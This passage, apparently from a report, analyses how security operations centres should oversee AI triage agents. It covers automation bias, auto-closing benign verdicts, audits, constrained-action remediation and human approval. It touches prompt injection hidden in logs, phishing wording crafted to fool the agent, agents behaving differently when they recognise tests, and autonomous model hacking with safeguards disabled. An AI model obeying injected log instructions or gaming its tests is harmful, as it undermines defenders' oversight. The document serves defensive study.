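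Some participants saw the suggestion at once. The forcing designs made people decide before seeing it, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. These designs had similar results, so the table combines them. It shows how often people chose the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | AI with an explanation | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
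| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those questions. Forcing did not significantly improve overall accuracy, because people also used good advice less. Judging by the figures, when the AI was right, about 72% of answers were correct with a plain explanation and 67% with forcing. Adding the AI's confidence to the explanation when the AI was unsure did not significantly help.

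Later studies mostly agree that deciding before seeing the advice protects people from wrong advice, but the size of the benefit varies. The strongest recent result comes from *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026). Trainee teachers in China chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in 12 classroom scenarios, and the AI's advice was misleading in six. When the advice was misleading, those who decided first gave the right final answer 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the advice first. Those who decided first did about as well as a group without AI. When the advice was good, the figures were 65.2% and 66.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

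Half of that advice was wrong, far more than a SOC would tolerate. If the 16.2-point gain and 1-point loss held elsewhere, deciding first would improve overall accuracy only when more than about 6% of the advice was wrong. That estimate is rough because the true loss could be zero or several points. It also weights all errors equally, which a SOC would not.

Professionals may react differently. In the X-ray study, Fogliato and colleagues had some radiologists record their own findings before seeing the AI's. These radiologists agreed with the AI slightly less often than those who saw its findings at once, whether it was right or wrong. After seeing its findings, they changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgements, including 5% of those that differed from the AI's. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists (94%, compared with about 90%), so they probably ignored much useful advice. Deciding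 first did not make them slower, perhaps because the others spent time considering the AI's findings.

Deciding first may help less against false assurances. In the X-ray study, it mainly reduced how often radiologists agreed with a red flag. When the AI had not flagged a finding, the two groups reported it about equally often, in 7% and 8% of cases. Deciding first might help more against an explicit "benign" verdict with reasons, which is a stronger assurance than a missing flag, but the study did not test that.

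Even people who have formed their own view can move a long way towards the AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, participants' final estimates were on average about halfway between their independent estimate and the AI's. The AI's influence seemed stronger under time pressure, which is common in a SOC. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of biased AI advice on judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

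Two other results are often counted in favour of deciding first, but they are weak evidence that it helps people catch errors. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes two experiments on legal judgements, in which people who had not yet seen wrong advice were more accurate than others who had. This shows that wrong advice makes people less accurate, but not that people who decide first would keep their answer. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people two well-known brain teasers. Those who could try first and then consult ChatGPT scored 67%, compared with 49% for those who had its help from the start. But ChatGPT's answers were always right, so there were no errors to catch, and participants could skip the first step. The group that could try first also consulted ChatGPT about twice as often, which suggests that an early attempt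 needn't make people reject good advice.

A milder form of forcing is to give only part of an explanation, so people have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this on two tasks, finding the shortest route through a network and correcting spelling and grammar. People relied on wrong suggestions less with partial explanations than with none, and least with full explanations. People can check a full answer quickly in these tasks, so hiding part of it may only have made checking harder.

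Forcing uses up analysts' time and goodwill. A 30-second wait on each of 120 alerts would take an hour of every shift. In the meal experiment, people tended to do better on the AI's wrong answers with the designs they liked and trusted less. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a researcher who expects professionals in fields such as medicine and law to put up with more friction than consumers. That is plausible, but an analyst with a long queue could still click any answer just to reveal the verdict.

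People who enjoy hard thinking also seem to gain more from cognitive forcing. Buçinca and colleagues found that it helped both these people and others identify the right ingredient to replace when the AI was wrong. But only those who enjoyed hard thinking got significantly better at the whole task, which included choosing a replacement.

If SOC analysts decided without any help, they would again have to do the slow lookups that the assistant is supposed to spare them. It would be better to show them the records the assistant has collected, have them enter a provisional decision, and only then reveal the assistant's verdict. The queue would also have to hide the assistant's ranking, because analysts could guess the verdict from an alert's position.

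## Which verdicts should a person check, and what may the system do alone?

Few SOCs have enough people to check every verdict, so they must decide which ones matter most. Software can reasonably act alone when a person can easily undo the action. It can also close some alerts alone, provided the SOC keeps testing the software with known attacks and has people recheck the cases where a miss would do the most harm. Actions that are severe or hard to reverse still need a person's approval.

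### Closing what the agent calls benign

Microsoft's phishing agent already closes the reported emails it judges harmless, so analysts see only the ones it flags. Bono argues that the trial supports this arrangement. Analysts who saw a benign verdict were much more likely than the control group to call the email harmless, whether or not the verdict was right. Bono therefore reasons that having analysts read the emails the agent judged harmless takes a lot of time and adds little protection.

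Analysts missed attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared partly because they had seen its verdict. Those who saw it caught 54% of these attacks, compared with 83% for the control group, which did not see it. The results therefore also support having analysts read the cleared emails without telling them the agent's verdict.

Suppose employees report 1,000 emails and 120 are malicious, close to the 12% in Microsoft's sample. At roughly the trial's rates of 80% precision and recall, the agent would flag 96 malicious emails and 24 harmless ones. It would clear the other 880, including 24 malicious ones.

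| What analysts read | Emails read | Attacks found | Share of attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged emails only | 120 | 84 | 70% | 13 |
| All emails, with verdicts | 1,000 | 97 | 81% | 133 |
| All emails, with benign verdicts hidden | 1,000 | 104 | 87% | 313 |

The agent flagged 80% of attacks and analysts caught 88% of those, so analysts who read only flagged emails would catch 70% of all attacks (0.80 × 0.88). Reading the cleared emails too would add 11 percentage points if analysts see the agent's verdict (0.20 × 0.54) and 17 if the verdict is hidden (0.20 × 0.83).

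Nobody has tested these three arrangements against each other, and the calculation assumes that the trial's rates would hold in a working SOC. Hiding the verdict has an advantage of about 6 points, but the small number of answers alone gives that estimate a margin of error of more than 3 points.

Analysts without the agent found about 80% of the attacks in the trial. By this calculation, a SOC that closes benign verdicts automatically would find fewer attacks than one with no agent, although its analysts would read only about an eighth as many emails. Bono sees no loss of protection because the difference in recall was not statistically significant. But the trial was designed to check whether recall stayed within about 3 points of the manual level, and its estimates are too uncertain to show that.

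An agent with better recall would do less harm. This one made no mistakes on the trial's original emails, but only 11 of them were malicious, and an agent with a true recall of 76% would have a 5% chance of catching all 11. Bono writes that 80% is close to what Microsoft measured on large random samples.

If the trial's times are in minutes, analysts would need about 27 hours to read the 880 cleared emails with verdicts shown and 35 hours with verdicts hidden. Adding half an hour for each false alarm brings the total to about 7 hours per extra attack found with verdicts shown, and 9 hours with verdicts hidden. At $50 an hour, each extra attack found would cost roughly $340 with verdicts shown and $460 with verdicts hidden. Automatic closing saves money only if a missed phishing attack costs less than that on average, which is doubtful when one stolen password can open a whole mailbox. Still,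 a company with 1,000 reports a week would need four or five more analysts to review cleared emails with verdicts hidden, and those analysts might prevent more harm on other work.

Full review makes sense only where attacks are fairly common. Here, 1 in 37 cleared emails is an attack. In the earlier example of a million alerts, the classifier cleared 989,906, including 5 attacks. If analysts reviewed all the cleared alerts as accurately as the control group did, they would find about 4 of the attacks and raise some 346,000 false alarms.

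### When the agent improves, or an attacker learns to fool it

Let r be the agent's recall and q the share of wrongly cleared attacks that analysts catch. Then

share of attacks found = 0.88 × r + q × (1 − r),

where q is 0 if nobody reads the cleared emails, 0.54 if analysts see the verdict and 0.83 if they don't.

| Agent's recall | Flagged emails only | All emails, with verdicts | All emails, with benign verdicts hidden |
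|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 87% | 88% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 86% | 88% |
| 80% | 70% | 81% | 87% |
| 40% | 35% | 68% | 85% |
| 0% | 0% | 54% | 83% |

The benefit of reading emails the agent cleared shrinks as the agent improves, and almost disappears at 99% recall. Once recall passes about 89%, most missed attacks are ones the agent flagged and an analyst dismissed. A SOC with a very good agent might therefore gain more by having a second person check flagged emails before anyone dismisses them.

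The bottom rows matter because average recall describes ordinary attacks. An attacker who finds a wording that the agent clears can send it to hundreds of employees, and the agent's recall on those emails is close to zero. If the system closed cleared emails automatically, no analyst would see them. If analysts checked the emails with the agent's verdicts hidden, they might catch most of them, although 83% is probably too high because an email that fools the agent may also fool people.

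A SOC should be most careful about closing alerts automatically when the attacker writes most of the evidence, as with email. The risk is lower when the verdict is based on records that an outsider can't influence, such as the SOC's own list of planned security tests.

### How to hide a verdict

If analysts see malicious verdicts but not benign ones, they will soon realise that a missing verdict means "benign". The 87% figure depends on the unlikely assumption that this doesn't affect them. Hiding all verdicts would solve the problem, but analysts would lose help on flagged emails, and the share of attacks found would fall to about 82%.

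The SOC could instead mix some flagged emails in with the cleared ones and show no verdict for any email in that group, so that a missing verdict would no longer reliably mean "benign". If it did this with a quarter of the flagged emails, analysts would miss one or two more attacks per 1,000 reports, and the share of attacks found would be about 86%.

Analysts may also pay less attention when attacks are rare. One in five emails in the control group's queue was malicious, compared with 1 in 37 of the cleared emails here. Adding flagged emails would raise that share to about 1 in 19, which might help analysts stay alert but would not recreate the trial's conditions.

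### What a clean audit can show

A SOC that closes alerts automatically can have people recheck a random sample. If the true miss rate among cleared alerts is p, the chance of finding no misses in n checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n × p is about 3, which gives a convenient rule:

if n checks find no misses, the miss rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

If a SOC checks 1,000 cleared alerts and finds no attacks, it can conclude that the tool probably misses fewer than 3 attacks per 1,000 cleared alerts. In the million-alert example, that limit would still allow almost 3,000 missed attacks, compared with 95 caught, so the tool's recall could be as low as 3%.

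The SOC would need about 600,000 checks that find no missed attack to show that the miss rate is no higher than 5 per million. At half an hour each, that would take one person 150 years. The 600,000 figure assumes that the checkers catch every attack. If they catch only 83%, the SOC would need about 720,000 checks.

Random audits are much more useful for reported phishing. If 300 checks of cleared emails find no attacks, then probably less than 1% of the 880 cleared emails, or fewer than 9, are attacks. Since the agent flagged 96 emails, its recall would be at least about 92%. If its recall were only 80%, 300 accurate checks would find about 8 missed attacks on average, so the audit would almost certainly reveal the low recall.

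### Planted attacks and targeted checks

Measuring recall takes far less work with planted attacks than with random checks, which need many cases to find enough attacks. The SOC can replay old attacks or have its own testers carry out harmless versions, then count how many the tool flags. If the tool flags all 60 planted attacks, its miss rate for attacks like these is probably below 3/60, or 5%.

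A SOC could also measure how well analysts catch false assurances by planting some like Bono's in its live queue. It should tell analysts that such tests happen, explain each one soon after they answer, and keep the false labels out of the training data.

A tool can pass every planted test and still miss a new kind of attack, because the SOC can plant only attacks it has thought of. An agent might also behave differently if it recognises a test, as the government guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) warns. Tests should therefore look like ordinary traffic, arrive at ordinary times and include recent tricks for fooling the tool.

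Targeted checks are better for finding the misses that would do the most harm. The value of rechecking an alert is roughly the chance that it is a missed attack times the harm that early discovery would prevent. Suppose a cleared alert about an administrator's account has a 1 in 50,000 chance of hiding an attack that would cost $5 million. An accurate check of that alert is worth about $100. For an ordinary account with a 1 in 200,000 chance of a $50,000 loss, a check is worth 25 cents. If each check costs $25, only the alert about the administrator's account is worth rechecking.

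Suppose that 10,000 of the cleared alerts in the million-alert example concern important accounts and servers, and that these include 2 of the 5 missed attacks. Checking all of them could find both attacks, while a random sample of 10,000 cleared alerts would have only about a 5% chance of including any of the five.

The SOC can also sample verdicts by type of detection. A tool might handle impossible-traveler alerts well but misjudge alerts about new mail-forwarding rules, and an average over all alerts could hide this. A few dozen checks of each type would expose a serious failure if attacks are common within that type, or after a change to the tool or the logs it reads.

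A SOC can't estimate its overall miss rate from targeted checks unless it corrects for how it chose them. Targeted checks also leave low-priority accounts unwatched, and attackers often start there. A sensible audit would focus mostly on important assets, use planted attacks to measure recall, and include a small random sample to find problems nobody expected.

### Limits on what the software can do

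A SOC can also reduce the harm from a wrong verdict by limiting what the software may do in response. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the language model can only choose actions from a fixed list and never writes a command itself. The options are to block an address, stop a program, quarantine or delete a file, disable a user, or run a script the SOC has prepared.

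The model also supplies the target, such as the address to block. Ordinary software checks that the action is on the list and that the target has the right format, then inserts the target into a ready-made command. A final check looks for forbidden programs and for characters that could add a second command. Even an attacker who fully controls the model's answer can't make the system take a kind of action that isn't on the list.

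They could still misuse an action on the list. The address of the company's own payroll server has a valid format, so the format check would not stop the model from blocking it. A SOC should add a list of accounts and machines that the software may not act on without approval, and a limit on how many it may act on in an hour. It should also leave an irreversible action off the list where a reversible one will do. An analyst can restore a quarantined file, but may not be able to recover a deleted one.

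Koutidis and colleagues tried the system on 54 alerts from three simulated attacks, and the model proposed 41 actions. In the password-guessing attack, all 36 of its proposals were to block the attacker's address, which was correct. In the attack using a malicious program, the model correctly proposed stopping the program but named the wrong target, in a format the system would have rejected. In the third attack, which misused a valid account, the model proposed four times to block the attacker's address but never proposed disabling the account.

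The researchers count the third result as a success for containment because blocking an address was a permitted action. But the attacker could have logged in again from another address. A closed list limits the damage from a wrong action but does little about an attack the software fails to stop. The test also ran in a mode where every action needed manual approval, and nobody approved any. It therefore does not show what would have happened to real computers.

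The system also has a filter that looks for injected instructions before the main model reads a log. With the filter, detection rose from 25.0% to 94.5% of 200 hostile inputs, and the filter wrongly blocked 1 of 1,000 harmless log lines, or 0.1%. These are good results for a filter that Koutidis and colleagues had barely adapted to security logs, but they have several limits:

- The hostile inputs came from public collections of harmful requests, which the researchers placed inside log lines. Such requests are easier to spot than a plausible false diagnosis.
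- The filter examined each input separately, so the test did not cover an attack spread over several log lines.
- The median time per request rose from 0.3 to 14 seconds. At that speed, the test computer could handle only about 6,000 requests a day one after another. A faster version caught only 58% of the hostile inputs.
- If 1 in 10,000 log lines contained an injection, more than 90% of the lines that the filter blocked would be harmless. The SOC would need a person to review them.

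The researchers have not tested the system in a working SOC, and they recommend keeping a person in the loop or accepting a delay.

### Which actions need approval?

*Careful adoption*, published by ASD's ACSC in Australia and partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, advises organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to start with little autonomy and expand it gradually. It also recommends that a person approve any high-impact action in advance, such as a system reset or the deletion of important records. The people who design or run the system should decide which actions need approval, because an agent deciding for itself might misjudge the risk or follow an attacker's instructions.

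The agencies also recommend rating each action by its likely impact and by how easily someone can reverse it. For the accountant's alert, a SOC might divide the work as follows:

| Action | Harm if the verdict is wrong | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Search more logs | A little computing time | The software |
| End the session and require a new login | The accountant logs in again | The software |
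| Lock the account overnight | The accountant can't work until someone unlocks it | The software, with review in the morning |
| Lock an account that runs the payroll system | Hundreds of people may not get paid | A person |
| Erase the accountant's laptop | Lost work and evidence | A person, after saving a copy |
| Close the alert | An attacker keeps reading the mail | The software only for types of alert that the SOC audits |

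The last row is easy to overlook because closing an alert changes nothing on the network, but a wrong closure can't always be fully undone. An analyst can reopen the case a week later, but by then the SOC may have deleted the logs and the attacker may have sent the forged invoice. If the software closes alerts on its own, the SOC should keep the evidence for some time and have cases reopen automatically when related activity appears.

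The agencies would also bar agents from changing logs, and would have a person review any request to delete logs before it is carried out. Otherwise, one wrong or manipulated action could destroy the evidence that would reveal it.

### The case for and against human approval

A person may know about things that aren't in the software's data, such as maintenance planned for tonight. Requiring a person's approval also makes someone responsible for the decision. The agencies warn that when several agents work together, it can be hard to trace which one caused a mistake, and they want organisations to decide in advance who is responsible. In *The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers*, Tilbury and Flowerday (2024) want experienced analysts to stay at the centre of a SOC's work. They also want analysts to be trained in the automated tools and the tools' performance to be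 reviewed regularly.

But approval helps only if people can tell good proposals from bad ones. In the Microsoft trial, analysts overruled the agent on 46% of the harmless emails it had wrongly flagged as malicious, and on 12% of the real attacks it had correctly flagged. If each of the 120 flagged emails in the earlier example led to a proposed action, and analysts judged those actions as accurately as they judged the verdicts, they would stop about 11 wrong actions and 12 right ones. Requiring approval would be worthwhile only if a wrong action did more harm than a missed attack. That could be true of shutting down a hospital's server, but is unlikely to be true of quarantining an email.

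But when most alarms are false, as in the million-alert example, approval would stop about 4,600 wrong actions and 11 right ones at the same rates. A SOC should therefore consider the precision of the alarms as well as the severity of the action. A tool that is usually wrong shouldn't lock accounts by itself, even if someone can unlock them the next day.

Human approval is a weaker check when it becomes routine. An analyst who has approved 200 sensible proposals may approve the next one without reading it, and the SOC then has someone to blame for a decision that nobody really checked. If only a few severe actions need approval, analysts have time to examine each one. The SOC could plant bad proposals to test whether analysts still reject them.

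A middle option is to let the software act immediately but allow a person to intervene. *Humans and Automation* treats this as a high level of automation, compared with a tool that only offers the analyst several possible responses. The review distinguishes this depth of automation from its breadth, or how many of the SOC's processes run automatically. A SOC could fully automate many harmless steps and leave a few severe ones to people.

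A SOC could let software handle some types of alert from start to finish, and give analysts the others with the collected evidence but no verdict. This division may suit the 720 analysts whom Tilbury and Flowerday surveyed about two stages of incident handling, since they showed little interest in sharing tasks with a machine. The survey measured preferences, though, so it doesn't show that the division would catch more attacks.

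Tilbury and Flowerday advise introducing automation gradually, and fieldwork gives this some support. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes how two researchers spent six months in a multinational company's SOC, where they and the staff built language-model tools for tasks such as writing log searches and finding the cause of an incident. The analysts were sceptical at first but came to use the tools regularly. Hahn and colleagues also cite earlier research in which analysts preferred to build trust by handing over low-risk tasks first. The study covered only one company, and regular use doesn't prove that the tools were accurate, so a SOC should base each step towards automation on measured errors and be ready to return a task to analysts.

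### Can people keep up with automated attacks?

The strongest objection to human approval is that it is slow. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, writes that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, but faster, more persistently and at lower cost.

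Tests by the UK AI Security Institute show how capable such attackers could become. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes.

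The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. More importantly for a SOC, no security team was watching. The tests therefore show that preventive controls may fail against such a model, but not whether analysts would have noticed the attack or stopped it in time. After an earlier test on a simpler network, the AI Security Institute noted that the model was not penalised for actions that would set off alerts. A model that had to avoid detection might be slower or fail more often.

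Even the fastest run would have left time for a person to approve a response within minutes. The response would have come too late if the alert had waited overnight for approval or if the software had wrongly closed it. Single steps can also do harm within seconds, such as when an attacker starts copying files. Koutidis and colleagues' system took between 19 and 58 seconds to propose an action after an alert, so in a SOC with no night shift, nearly all of the delay would come from waiting for a person.

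This is a good reason to let software take quick, reversible steps that give defenders more time, such as ending a session or cutting one laptop off from the network. It is a weaker reason to let software close alerts alone, because a wrong closure gives an attacker more time. In September, the centre's chief technology officer for architecture, Dave Chismon, warned that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chismon expects automated defences to struggle to keep pace. Attackers lose little when their agents fail, even many times, but one wrong action by a defender's agent can shut down the business it protects.
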